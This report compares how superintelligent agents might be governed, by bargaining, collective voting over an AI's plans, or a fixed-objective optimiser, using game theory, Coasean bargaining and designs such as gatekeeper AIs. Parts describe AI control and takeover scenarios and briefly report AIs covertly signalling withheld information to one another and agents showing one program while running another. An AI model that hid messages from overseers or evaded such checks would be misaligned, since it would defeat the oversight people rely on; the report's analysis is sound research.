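# How a society of superintelligent agents could be governed: bargaining, collective voting or a single optimiser

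## The three arrangements and the standards for judging them

A superintelligent agent is an artificial agent or enhanced human that far exceeds present humans in nearly every kind of thinking and pursues its own aims or those of whoever it serves. If many such agents shared a world, their aims would sometimes conflict over energy, territory and computing power, and over what sort of society to build with these resources. They would need a way to settle these conflicts, and this report compares three distinct options. The agents could strike deals with no authority above them, jointly control the plans of one powerful AI, or all be ruled by a single system with an objective that nobody may change.

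Nobody has built a superintelligent agent. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) explicitly assume that one will arrive, without arguing that it will, and ask what good policy would look like in that case. The comparison of the three arrangements rests on the same assumption.

### Who decides, and whether the aim can change

For any arrangement, it helps to ask who decides what happens when aims conflict and whether the aim behind those decisions can change later.

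Under bargaining, agents settle conflicts by voluntary deals, mostly between two parties, and no central authority makes or enforces rules. Each agent decides what to do with what it holds. The agents have no common aim, and each can change its own, although deals it has already made may still constrain it.

Under collective control, a powerful AI proposes and carries out plans, which the society's members can approve, amend or reverse by an agreed voting rule. The AI's aim is whatever the members last voted for.

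A fixed-objective optimiser is a single ruling system that chooses whatever scores highest on an objective that no one can change once the system starts. Other agents can have a say only when the objective is being written, and they may not have one even then.

Collective control and a fixed-objective optimiser could use identical hardware, with an equally capable AI at the top. They differ in whether anyone can still give that AI a new aim. A human dictatorship is neither collective, because one person decides, nor fixed in its objective, because that person can change their mind.

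An essay from the research organisation Forethought makes a similar distinction for society at large, between utopianism and "viatopia". Utopianism means working out an ideal end-state and then aiming at it. Viatopia is a more general goal that leaves the end-state open while people work out what a flourishing society would be. According to the essay, utopianism has a bad track record. That is a fair judgement of human planners, but their record is weaker evidence about a planner far more capable than any human.

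### Why a singleton need not be a single optimiser

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "singleton", which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It can also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the division of territory. This definition is much broader than one all-powerful machine with one goal, with which the term is easily confused.

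This definition leaves open what the agency consists of and what its goals are. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, a friendly superintelligent machine, and a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominates the world. He wrote that a singleton "need not be monolithic". It could contain a huge variety of independent agents with their own goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their elected representatives could choose the singleton's goals. Even a machine singleton might only enforce a few background conditions, such as basic security, and otherwise go unnoticed.

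The opposite of a singleton is a multipolar world, in which several agents hold independent power and none can overrule the rest. Even a government of the whole Earth would not count as a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

A fixed-objective optimiser that rules everyone is a singleton. Collective control is a singleton only if nobody outside the membership can threaten or overrule it. If a rival bloc runs its own AI, the world is multipolar and the voting happens inside one part of it. Bargaining without a central authority belongs to a multipolar world, but Bostrom allowed that a moral code could amount to a singleton. A code that tells its followers to favour one another could spread if they can monitor one another well enough that holdouts find it in their interest to join. If it spread everywhere and prescribed enough to coordinate behaviour at the level of world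 society, he would call the result a singleton. A trading society with very strong norms could drift into this without anyone founding a government.

A singleton's power to prevent threats protects its existence but leaves it free to change its policies. A world republic, for example, might be impossible to overthrow and still rewrite its laws every year. So an argument for a singleton, such as that it could stop arms races, does not by itself support giving it a fixed objective.

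It is unclear which kind of world to expect. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton, partly because human organisation has grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) call the idea of a single enormous mind "almost certainly wrong". They argue that each earlier jump in intelligence came from a new social unit, first through larger primate groups, then through language, and then through writing and bureaucracy. They expect the next jump to involve billions of humans and perhaps trillions of AI agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) claims only that general AI may first emerge from a network of specialised agents. Both sides could be right, because they are partly addressing different questions. Evans et al. describe how intelligence arises,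 while Bostrom's hypothesis concerns who holds final authority, and many different agents can live under one authority.

### How the agents would differ from human citizens

Human institutions are built around people who have one body, die within about a century, cannot open up their minds for inspection, and can break most promises. Superintelligent agents might differ in all four ways. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld argue that AI agents differ in some ways from those traditionally studied in game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, and propose a research agenda on that basis. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn list features that digital minds may have, including rapid copying, different running speeds, precisely editable goals and potentially indefinite lifespans. An enhanced human with a biological brain would have few of these.

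Copying is the safest of the four differences to assume, at least for software, but it still requires assuming that an agent would have the hardware to run its copies and the freedom to make them. Copies would multiply the agent's labour and, under a rule of one vote per person, its votes.

The assumption that agents live indefinitely depends on security as much as on technology. Software does not age, but it survives only if somebody keeps it running and nobody deletes it. If agents do live indefinitely, they have a personal stake in the very distant future, and they can no longer count on a ruler's death to make change possible.

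*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) points out that agents able to read each other's code could make kinds of commitment that humans can't. For example, a program could cooperate only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. Two copies of it would cooperate, and neither owner would gain by swapping in a program that cheats, because the other program would then refuse to cooperate. This works only if each program sees the other's exact code, which *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) calls "a strong descriptive assumption". In most practical settings, an agent can at best query another and observe its answers, or may know little more than the other's model family. The agents would also need a way to make sure that the code shown is the code that will run.

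The ability to bind oneself is the most doubtful of the four. Hadfield and Koh describe an agent that chooses its preferences for the next period so that its altered self will better serve its present aim. An agent could bind itself to a promise this way. But an agent that can rewrite itself can presumably undo the promise too, unless we also assume that something prevents later edits. Without that assumption, the agents face a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side cannot bind itself to keep it.

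Evans and colleagues report that present AI agents can already fork into copies, give the copies subtasks and recombine the results, but these agents largely lack the other features. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), language models wrote programs that read each other before playing, but this exposed only the programs, not the models that wrote them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that mutual transparency of code has "yet to find practical applications". Hadfield and Koh say it is disputed whether language models have stable preferences at all. Duclaux and colleagues cite reports that agents in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incidents ended their own runs to obtain information for others, which is hard to reconcile with simple self-interest.

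### Utility, efficiency and the disagreement point

In economics, a utility function represents an agent's preferences, including how it ranks gambles, by giving each outcome a numerical score. A gamble's score is the average of its possible outcomes' scores, weighted by their probabilities. For example, an agent that scores three outcomes at 10, 7 and 0 is indifferent between getting the middle outcome for certain and taking a gamble with a 70% chance of the best and a 30% chance of the worst.

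The scale is arbitrary, so doubling every score, or adding 5 to all of them, describes the same preferences. If one agent scores an outcome at 10 and another at 5, that does not show that the first cares more. Two agents can trade without comparing how much they care, since each only has to prefer the deal to no deal. An optimiser whose objective adds up everyone's utility has to make that comparison, and whoever decides how to weight each agent's scores has a great deal of influence over the result.

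An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Bostrom and colleagues call an outcome inefficient if some other possible outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody. Their examples are wasted resources and forgone gains from cooperation.

Pareto efficiency is a weak test. If two agents both want bread, giving all ten loaves to one of them is Pareto-efficient. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026), which defends markets under democratic government as the best system for the far future, notes that competitive markets reach Pareto-efficient outcomes under certain conditions. Those conditions fail where there are monopolies, side effects on third parties, or high transaction costs (the costs of finding partners, negotiating a deal and enforcing it). Even where the conditions hold, prices track wealth rather than welfare.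 An extra dollar usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so a transfer from rich to poor can raise total welfare, but it isn't a Pareto improvement because it leaves the rich person worse off.

The disagreement point is what each party gets if no deal is made. Suppose two agents could produce 10 together, while alone one would get 3 and the other 1. A deal creates a gain of 6, and neither agent will voluntarily accept less than it could get alone. If they split the gain equally, they end with 6 and 4. If the stronger agent then finds a way to get 5 alone, the gain shrinks to 4, and an equal split gives 7 and 3. They still produce 10 together, but the stronger agent takes more of it, so agents who expect to bargain have a reason to improve what they could get alone.

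### Three agents and a common project

The following example illustrates these ideas throughout the comparison. Three agents, A, B and C, each hold 30 units of a resource. An agent gets a benefit of 1 from each unit it spends privately, while each unit spent on a common project gives all three agents a benefit of 0.4 each. The project is a public good because it benefits everyone who values it, and nobody can exclude an agent that contributed nothing.

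Write $g_A$, $g_B$ and $g_C$ for the contributions, each between 0 and 30. Agent $i$ then ends up with

$$u_i = (30 - g_i) + 0.4\,(g_A + g_B + g_C).$$

For example, if A contributes 10 units, B contributes 5 and C contributes nothing, the project receives 15 units and gives 6 to each agent.

| Agent | Contributes | Keeps | Gets from the project | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 20 | 6 | 26 |
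| B | 5 | 25 | 6 | 31 |
| C | 0 | 30 | 6 | 36 |

The example assumes that each agent cares only about its own total, that all three know the numbers, and that the tenth unit is worth as much as the first. It also counts one point for A the same as one point for B, which sets aside the problem of comparing utilities. The three agents start out equal, so any question about weak parties needs a version in which they start out unequal.

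The arrangements differ in how $g_A$, $g_B$ and $g_C$ are set. Under bargaining, a unit goes into the project only if its owner agrees, perhaps in return for a promise from someone else. Under collective control, the AI proposes all three numbers and the members vote, so it matters whether a proposal needs two votes or all three. A fixed-objective optimiser sets the numbers to maximise its score. Someone must decide beforehand whether that score is the sum of the three totals, the lowest of the three, or something else, and no one can correct the choice afterwards.

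### Four questions for each arrangement

Goldstein and Salib distinguish between looking for the best outcomes and looking for the best institutions, and they think the institutions deserve more attention. That seems right for this comparison, because agents who disagree about what an ideal world contains can still agree on whether an arrangement would collapse, or on what it would leave to the weakest of them. Four standards cover most of what matters in judging the arrangements.

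Stability depends on whether any agent or group of agents could gain by breaking the arrangement, and whether it would succeed if it tried. A minimal version of this test in game theory is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing its own choice alone. A society needs more than that, because groups can defect together, newcomers arrive, and the balance of power shifts. In the example, the test is whether an agent that had promised 10 units would do better to hold them back, and what the other two could do about it.

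An arrangement is efficient if there is no other attainable outcome that someone would prefer and nobody would mind, after counting the resources needed to run the arrangement, including those used for negotiation, voting, monitoring and enforcement. In the example, the three totals share a unit, so we can also add them to see how much value an arrangement leaves unused.

To judge fairness, we compare what the worst-placed agent gets with its disagreement point and with what the others get. People disagree deeply about what fairness requires, and this comparison does not resolve that, but it gives them numbers to argue over. Bostrom and colleagues add a minimum that many moral views could accept: everyone whom the transition to superintelligence exposes to risk should receive some share of the benefits, including people who never heard of it and never agreed to it. They also count participation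 and consent among the things at stake, so it matters whether an agent had a say as well as what share of the goods it gets.

Lock-in is a state in which a feature of society, such as its rulers, rules, values or property claims, becomes very hard to change for a very long time. To judge an arrangement by this standard, we ask which features of the society its members could still change after a very long time, by what steps, and what they would have to give up to do so. Lock-in differs from stability. A constitution can last for ages while the policies under it keep changing, and a disorderly multipolar world can still make one thing permanent, such as the claims of whoever reached distant resources first. If B came to dislike the common project after a hundred years, we would want to know whether the three contributions could still change, who would have to agree, and what B would have to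 give up to try.

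## The case for bargaining without a central authority

### Coase's argument

In 1960 the economist Ronald Coase argued that two parties may not need a third to settle their conflict. Suppose that smoke from a factory does 100 of damage a year to the laundry next door, and that a filter would cost the factory 60 a year. If the laundry has a right to clean air, the factory will fit the filter, because paying the laundry to put up with the smoke would cost at least 100. If the factory has a right to emit smoke, the laundry will offer it between 60 and 100 to fit the filter, and both will be better off. The factory fits the filter in both cases, and the right determines only who pays for it.

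If the filter cost 150, the smoke would continue whoever held the legal right. If the laundry had a right to clean air, the factory would pay it between 100 and 150 to accept the smoke. Otherwise, the laundry would not buy the filter, because it would cost more than clean air is worth to the laundry.

Economists call the general claim the Coase theorem. If the parties have clear rights and it costs nothing to find, negotiate and enforce deals, they will bargain their way to a Pareto-efficient outcome, whoever holds the rights at the start. If another attainable outcome is better for someone and worse for nobody, the parties can still make a deal to reach it, and nothing stops them from doing so. In a stronger version, they reach the same outcome whoever starts with the rights, but this also requires that getting richer or poorer does not change what they are willing to pay for.

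Coase used bargaining without transaction costs as a benchmark, because real deals take time and money to negotiate. If factory smoke drifts over ten thousand homes and costs each a cent a day, nobody will negotiate ten thousand contracts, so the usual solution is a government rule. People who favour bargaining expect very capable AI agents to make most of those contracts quick and inexpensive to negotiate.

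### The truck that pays to enter a street

Krier's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* gives the fullest picture of how bargaining without a central authority might work. Krier works on AI policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He imagines that everyone has an agent that knows their preferences in detail and can negotiate with millions of other agents. A deal that costs $10,000 in legal fees today might then cost pennies.

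One of his cases is a delivery truck planning its route past the home of a child with asthma:

1. The family's agent knows about the asthma and broadcasts a high price for bringing diesel fumes into the street. Other residents' agents broadcast their own prices.
2. The truck's agent adds these up into a "clean air fee" and compares it with the cost of another route.
3. If the fee is 3 dollars and the detour costs 5, the truck pays and drives through, and the residents share the 3 dollars. If the fee is 8 dollars, it goes round.
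4. An automated escrow, which holds the payment until the conditions are met, can collect the money, and a company that dodges its fees gets a bad reputation.

If a neighbour goes into labour and needs the fastest route to hospital, the other agents can drop their prices to zero because their owners want her to get there.

A ban on trucks would treat a vital delivery and a trivial one alike, and having no rule would let a driver harm the child to save a few cents. The fee separates these cases without any official having to know about the asthma. Krier takes this point from Friedrich Hayek, who argued that central planners cannot have the local knowledge that people reveal through their choices. Hayek had human planners in mind, and his argument is weaker against a central AI that could question everyone's agent directly.

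Krier also expects easier bargaining to help people who are too scattered to organise today. If a factory wanted to raise its emissions, the agents of 10,000 residents could form a coalition almost instantly and name one price for all of them. He suggests ways to deal with owners who hold out for unreasonable sums, such as pooling a neighbourhood's demands into a single offer.

However, Krier leaves three jobs to the state. The first is to decide whether residents start with a right to clean air or drivers start with a right to the road. The bargaining works either way, but the choice makes one side richer, and Krier would leave it to existing law and democratic politics. The second is to make the trucking company pay if it refuses, and for this he calls courts "non-negotiable". The third is to prohibit some things outright, since nobody can bargain with a person who intends to release a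 pathogen. A society with no central authority would have to find another way to settle starting rights and enforce deals.

### What cheaper deals would change

In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) expect markets in which AI agents trade to benefit from lower search, communication and contracting costs, but also to face new frictions such as congestion.

Some of the gains come from how agents would bargain. Classic models assume that people want to finish a negotiation quickly because their time is scarce. An AI agent is limited by computing power instead, so it can start early, talk to many partners at once and keep going for longer. Shahidi and colleagues give the example of an agent that starts negotiating a summer 2027 rental in January 2026.

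Other gains come from market designs that economists have known about for decades but could rarely use. In the deferred acceptance algorithm of 1962, for example, job seekers apply to employers in order of preference. Each employer provisionally keeps the best applicants so far and rejects the rest, who try the next employer on their lists. When the applications stop, no worker and employer would both prefer each other to the matches they got, which matters a great deal where no authority can hold people to their matches. The algorithm needs everyone to rank all their options. That is exhausting for a person facing thousands of jobs, but an agent could work out a ranking from a description of what its owner wants.

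Markets can also become congested when deals take little effort to propose. When AI makes it easy to write a tailored job application, employers receive floods of them and find it harder to pick the right candidate. Sellers may respond to capable shopping agents by getting better at disguising their prices. Shahidi and colleagues think the net effect on welfare is an open empirical question. They explicitly set aside artificial superintelligence, so their work shows how easier dealmaking changes markets among less capable agents. Superintelligent agents would be better at finding deals, and presumably also at disguising bad ones.

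### A civilisation with no single goal

An older version of the case puts more weight on safety than on cost. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argue in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* that civilisation is already a superintelligence. It solves problems that no individual could, through networks of people, institutions and machines that make requests of one another. It has no utility function, but people take part in a voluntary exchange only if they expect to benefit, so voluntary exchange tends, imperfectly, to produce changes that help someone and harm nobody. They conclude that we should strengthen this process and let new AIs join it, rather than try to replace it with a designed ruler.

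Proponents of bargaining give two arguments against designing a single AI to rule. First, philosophers have disagreed for thousands of years about what is good, and a plan that depends on giving one AI the right goal can't make people safe until that question is answered. Agents who trade don't need to answer it, because each can pursue its own idea of the good. Second, designers who could constrain an AI well enough to give it the right goal wouldn't need a single ruler, because they could use the same ability to keep AIs from taking over, and could deploy many of them on behalf of different people.

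The second argument is incomplete, because being able to constrain your own AI doesn't mean you can constrain a rival's. Peterson and colleagues partly answer this by pointing out that civilisation has largely survived corporations and states, which they count as superintelligences with diverse interests. This is some evidence, but those institutions consist of humans, who think at human speed and can quit or leak information.

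Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter from a book that develops the same programme, explains why powerful agents might respect the system. An agent that is small compared with everyone else gets most of what it wants through other agents' work, so it has an interest in upholding the rules that let it trade with them. According to the chapter, this reasoning fails if one agent grows nearly as large as the rest of the world combined.

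The programme does include something like a common enforcer. To guard against advanced weapons, Peterson and colleagues propose a network of automated watchers that also watch each other and act physically against any that malfunction. They write that it would "create and maintain an effective monopoly of force". No one would be in charge of the network, but it could qualify as a singleton in Bostrom's sense, and the bargaining would take place within it.

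### Rights to contract and to own property

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, so that humans and AIs keep trading when either might prefer to destroy the other.

They start with a small trade. The buyer's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Seller delivers | Seller keeps the goods |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer pays** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
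| **Buyer keeps the money** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the seller does, the buyer gets more by keeping the money, and whatever the buyer does, the seller gets more by keeping the goods. So both cheat and get 1 each, although an honest trade would have given them 3 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. An enforceable contract changes the payoffs, because a cheater has to pay damages and legal costs. In Salib and Goldstein's version, cheating an honest partner then yields 2 instead of 5, and both sides do best by keeping the bargain.

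They model the larger conflict in a similar way. If only one side attacks, it gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000, and if neither does, each gets 3,000. Attacking is again the better choice whatever the other side does. A contract not to attack would not help, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to hear the case.

A court can enforce small trades one at a time, and the two sides can keep making them. At 3 points per trade, 1,667 trades are worth 5,001 points, more than an attacker could seize. Each side then has a selfish reason to keep the other alive. The contracts need support from other rights. If an AI can't own property, someone can confiscate its earnings, and if it can't sue for harm, an offer to trade with it may really be a threat.

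The figure of 1,667 assumes that a point in the distant future is worth as much as a point today. With Salib and Goldstein's own numbers, even a small discount can mean that no number of trades is enough, though they write that discounting would in general just mean that more trades are needed. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of them adds up to only 3,000, which doesn't make up for the 5,000. The discount has to be below 0.06% per trade. Larger or faster trades would loosen this limit, but the argument still has to assume patience. Even when trade is worth more, mutual attack remains an equilibrium, since a side that expects an attack does better to strike too.

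The argument also holds only if each side has something to offer. Salib and Goldstein appeal to comparative advantage. A lawyer who bills 1,000 dollars an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, while an accountant would take an hour and charge 300 dollars. The lawyer hires the accountant because doing the taxes herself would mean giving up 500 dollars of work. In the same way, an AI that is short of computer chips might pay humans to maintain its machines even if it could do this better. An AI that is short of energy might not, because humans use energy too. Salib and Goldstein accept that their case fails for an AI so powerful that it could win a war with trivial losses and had nothing to gain from trade.

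Salib and Goldstein's argument fits a society of superintelligent agents with roughly equal power better than it fits humans facing AIs, because each agent could inflict heavy losses on an attacker and would probably have something the others want. However, they rely on courts throughout. They discuss research on neighbours who settle disputes through norms and reputation, and conclude that this works in small, close communities but that formal law becomes vital as dealings get more complex and impersonal.

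### Which deal the agents would strike

Coase's argument implies that the agents will reach an efficient deal, but there are usually many efficient deals, and they divide the gains differently. The common project shows this if A holds 50 units and B and C hold 20 each. Agent $i$, with holding $h_i$, ends up with

$$u_i = (h_i - g_i) + 0.4\,(g_A + g_B + g_C).$$

An agent that contributes a unit gets back only 0.4, so with no deal nobody contributes. The disagreement point is therefore 50 for A and 20 each for B and C. A deal between two agents doesn't help, because each unit would bring the pair only 0.8. All three together get 1.2 from each unit, so they need a deal that includes everyone. If they all contributed everything they had, each would end up with 36. B and C would each gain 16, but A would lose 14 and refuse.

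In 1950 the mathematician John Nash showed how to single out one deal. He proposed four conditions that a reasonable solution should meet:

- The outcome is Pareto-efficient.
- Agents in identical positions get identical gains.
- Rescaling an agent's utility function, or adding a constant to it, changes nothing real.
- If some options that nobody chose become unavailable, the choice stays the same.

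The only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the outcome with the largest product of the agents' gains over the disagreement point. The proof first rescales the utilities so that this outcome gives each of the $n$ agents a gain of exactly 1. No available outcome can then have gains that add up to more than $n$. If one did, the agents could raise the product with a lottery that gave that outcome a small chance and otherwise kept the original one. The proof then considers a larger problem in which the agents can reach every outcome whose gains add up to $n$ or less. All the agents are in identical positions there, so the first two conditions require a gain of 1 each. Under the fourth condition, this choice stays the same when the added outcomes are removed, and under the third, it stays the same when the rescaling is undone.

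In the example, the total gain is largest, at 18, when all 90 units go into the project. Splitting it equally, at 6 each, would require each agent to contribute 30 units, but B and C have only 20. The product is largest when they contribute all of it. If A contributes $x$, the project receives $40 + x$ units, A gains $0.4(40 + x) - x$, and B and C each gain $0.4(40 + x) - 20$. The agents therefore maximise

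$$(16 - 0.6x)\,(0.4x - 4)^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $0.8(16 - 0.6x) = 0.6(0.4x - 4)$, so $x = 15.2/0.72 \approx 21.1$.

| Agent | Holds | Contributes | Keeps | Gets from the project | Total | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 21.1 | 28.9 | 24.4 | 53.3 | 3.3 |
| B | 20 | 20 | 0 | 24.4 | 24.4 | 4.4 |
| C | 20 | 20 | 0 | 24.4 | 24.4 | 4.4 |

The three totals add up to 102.2, compared with 90 if there is no deal and 108 if every unit goes into the project. The deal is still Pareto-efficient, because each further unit from A would leave A 0.6 worse off, and B and C have no units left to offer in return. If B and C could transfer some of their benefit from the project, they could each give A 10 to contribute everything, and the totals would be 56, 26 and 26. So even free bargaining leaves some value unused when the parties who want more of something have nothing to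 offer for it.

Nash's conditions describe a reasonable deal, but they don't show that selfish agents would reach it. Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model suggests that two such agents might. They take turns making offers, and a deal is worth less to both of them the longer it takes. If they are equally patient and can reply quickly, they settle very close to Nash's solution. If one is more patient, it gets more. When three or more agents must all agree, models of this kind allow many different outcomes.

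Krier leaves it to the state to assign the rights that agents start from when they bargain. Without such an authority, each agent starts from its disagreement point, which is whatever it can hold on to by itself, and it may try to improve that position by threatening the others.

### Enforcing deals without a court

The simplest way to enforce a deal without a court is to refuse to deal again with anyone who cheats. Suppose the buyer and seller in the table above have no contract, but after each trade they meet again with probability $p$. If both always keep their bargains, each can expect $3/(1-p)$ in total. A cheat gets 5 once and then 1 in every later meeting, for an expected total of $5 + p/(1-p)$. Keeping the bargain yields at least as much as cheating when $p$ is at least one half.

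The deal over the common project takes more patience. If A secretly kept its 21.1 units for one round, it would gain 12.7. B and C would then stop contributing, because a project with only two contributors loses them money. A would lose the 3.3 it gains from the deal in every later round, so it does better to keep its word only if the chance of another round is at least 79%. Agents that live indefinitely and expect to go on dealing with each other could easily meet this condition.

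Reputation works only if a cheat can't come back under a new name. Shahidi and colleagues warn that one party could create many fake identities, and this would be easy for software that can copy itself. Traders can protect themselves by demanding proof of identity or a deposit, or by starting newcomers on small deals.

Escrow works even if the agents will never deal with each other again. The three agents could send their units to a program that passes them on to the project only if 21.1, 20 and 20 units have all arrived, and otherwise returns them. If A held back its units, it would cancel the deal and end up with 50 instead of 53.3. The program has no power over anyone who hasn't deposited something, so it isn't an authority in the relevant sense.

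Foresight Institute's chapter has a similar example, in which Alice and Bob each give their AI agent instructions that the other can read. Alice's agent will transfer her contribution as soon as Bob has made his. Bob's agent will release his contribution within an hour of receiving Alice's. With the instructions as worded, the deal would never go through, because each agent waits for the other to move first. An escrow would solve this by collecting both contributions before releasing either.

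Programs can also avoid the problem without an escrow if they can read each other before they act. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz developed this idea in 2004 and called it "program equilibrium". Each player submits a program that reads the text of the other player's program and then makes the move on the player's behalf.

Suppose the buyer and seller trade once, with no contract, and both submit the kind of program mentioned earlier, which keeps the bargain with an exact copy of itself and cheats any other program. The texts match, so the buyer pays, the seller delivers and each gets 3. If the seller submits any other program, the texts differ, so the buyer's program keeps the money and the seller gets at most 1, by keeping the goods. The buyer faces the same choice, so neither has a reason to switch. Tennenholtz showed that programs like this can support any outcome that gives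 each player at least what it could secure against a hostile opponent. This includes very lopsided deals, so readable programs can enforce a bargain without making it fair.

Comparing texts is fragile, because a single extra space would make two otherwise identical programs cheat each other. Later researchers, including Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and Andrew Critch, studied programs that keep the bargain if they can prove that the other program will keep it too, and otherwise cheat. A program that always cheats can't exploit them, because there is no valid proof that it will keep the bargain.

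When two of these programs meet, they avoid getting stuck like Alice's and Bob's agents, thanks to a result in logic called Löb's theorem. According to the theorem, if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. Here the statement is "both programs keep the bargain". If it had a proof, both programs would find the proof and keep the bargain, which would make the statement true. The formal system can prove this conditional, so by the theorem it can prove the statement. Both programs then find a proof and keep the bargain, even if different people wrote them in different ways. Critch showed that a version of this works for programs with limited computing time.

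All of this assumes that the agents can read each other, which real agents might not be able to do. A large AI model consists of billions of numbers, and nobody can prove from them how it will behave in general. An agent could also show one program and run another. Foresight Institute's chapter points out that people trust each other partly because they are bad at hiding their motives, and that AIs may not have this limit. It describes an experiment in which an AI had bad news about Microsoft that it was not supposed to disclose. When asked whether to invest, it talked about clouds on the horizon, and a second AI correctly understood this as a warning.

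The best reply is that the agents can write a small program that holds the stakes and carries out the deal, and read that instead of each other's minds. Language models have already played games through short programs that their opponents could inspect. People can verify small programs much more thoroughly than large models. Peterson and colleagues cite seL4, the core of an operating system, which has a formal proof of its security and withstood a full-scale test attack. That proof assumes that the hardware behaves as its designers describe, so the agents would also need a machine that they all trust.

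This reply covers anything a small program can hold or control, such as money, access to computers or the units for the common project. It doesn't cover the quality of a piece of research or what an agent does elsewhere. To enforce a promise not to build weapons around a distant star, for example, the agents would have to rely on reputation and on watching one another.

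## The case for collective control of an AI's plans

The bargain over the common project left value unused because A, with 50 units, would contribute only 21.1 of them. Under majority rule, B and C could vote that everyone contributes everything, which would leave no value unused and give each agent 36. B and C would each be 11.6 better off than under the bargain, and A would be 17.3 worse off. Much of the case for collective control, and many of the worries about it, rest on this power to bind a member who would rather stay out.

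### From a proposal to a report

Nobody has run a society this way, but two researchers have described most of the machinery. Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, argues against handing a large task to one opaque agent that both plans and acts. He would have some AI systems draft competing plans, others criticise them, and others carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with a budget and a schedule. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, the software engineer David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, adds a stage at which stakeholders vote. Together the two designs suggest a procedure like this:

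1. Members tell the AI what they want. Some AI services help them put it precisely, and others look for outcomes that fit the stated wishes but that members would hate.
2. The AI drafts several plans. It forecasts the effects of each, and also what will happen if nobody does anything.
3. Members judge the plans with the help of independent critics.
4. A voting rule turns their judgements into a decision to adopt, amend or reject a plan.
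5. The AI carries out the plan in steps and reports the results against its forecasts, and members can amend or reverse what remains.

Drexler separates the roles of drafting, judging and carrying out plans because a system that did all three would have many chances to hide a bad plan. He also treats a poorly explained plan as a good candidate for rejection, which makes the AI responsible for explaining its plans well.

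The vote in davidad's design is narrower than this. Software calculates how much each stakeholder would gain from each policy and selects a Pareto-efficient bargain, which a weighted majority can then only accept or reject. Voters who can't amend a proposal depend heavily on whoever drafts it.

### Plans, goals or limits

Voting on every plan gives members the closest control, but an AI that helps to run an economy makes far too many decisions for that. Members would have to choose the important ones to vote on, or trust the AI to choose them.

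The economist Robin Hanson would have people vote on goals instead. His paper *Futarchy* proposes that elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, which might combine GDP with health, leisure and the environment. Speculators would then bet on how each proposed policy would affect that measure. Some bets would count only if the policy became law, and others only if it didn't. If bettors expected a welfare score of 104 with a new port and 101 without it, the proposal to build it would become law. Hanson said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that democracy aggregates both values and information, and that he would replace only the way it aggregates information, because that part works badly.

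His evidence is that betting markets have beaten racetrack experts, opinion polls and Hewlett Packard's own forecasts of its printer sales. Those bets didn't decide what would happen. When bets decide whether a policy is adopted, comparing the welfare bettors expect with and without it can mislead. If bettors think a government will adopt emergency powers only when war is close, they will expect low welfare with the powers even if the powers would help.

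A very capable AI could make the forecasts itself, but it would still be worth letting other agents bet against it, because a market pays outsiders to find the AI's mistakes. Even the best forecaster can't make up for a bad goal. If the welfare measure leaves out forests, a plan to cut them all down can pass, so the members have to notice the omission and change the measure.

Members could also set limits on what any plan may do and leave the AI free within them. davidad wants a formal specification that rules out some of the worst outcomes and guarantees a minimum of good ones. For example, it might guarantee everyone enough resources to maintain at least their previous standard of living. He compares such limits to laws and prefers them to extrapolating what people would ideally want. In his architecture, however, stakeholders negotiate over principles and outcomes and then vote on the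 plan.

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), a call for proposals from a British research funding agency, describes something closer to a vote on limits. ARIA wanted tools to help stakeholders deliberate about safety specifications and acceptable risks, such as how often society would tolerate an accident that kills a given number of people. One open problem it listed was how to combine stakeholders' views when their goals and risk tolerances can't be reconciled.

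*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) proposes enforcing the limits with a "gatekeeper", an AI that allows another AI to act only within the agreed specification. The gatekeeper would require a proof that the chance of serious harm stays below a set bound, and people would audit the model of the world behind the proof. It could still allow a harm that the model omits. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme shifted its focus in May 2026 towards proof tools and cybersecurity. Better proof tools would help a gatekeeper, but the question of who sets its limits would remain open.

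### Consent and pooled judgement

A trade needs agreement only from the people who make it, even if it affects others, whereas collective control gives every member a say in what the AI does to them. Even if the AI knows better than they do, that doesn't entitle it to decide for them, just as a doctor's knowledge of what you should eat doesn't entitle her to control your diet. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls the step from superior knowledge to a right to rule the "expert/boss fallacy".

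Majority rule involves weaker consent than a contract. A never agreed to lose 17.3 and at most agreed to the voting rule. Accepting the rule might still have been reasonable if A expected to win other votes. Goldstein and Salib note that losers accept elections because they expect further chances to win.

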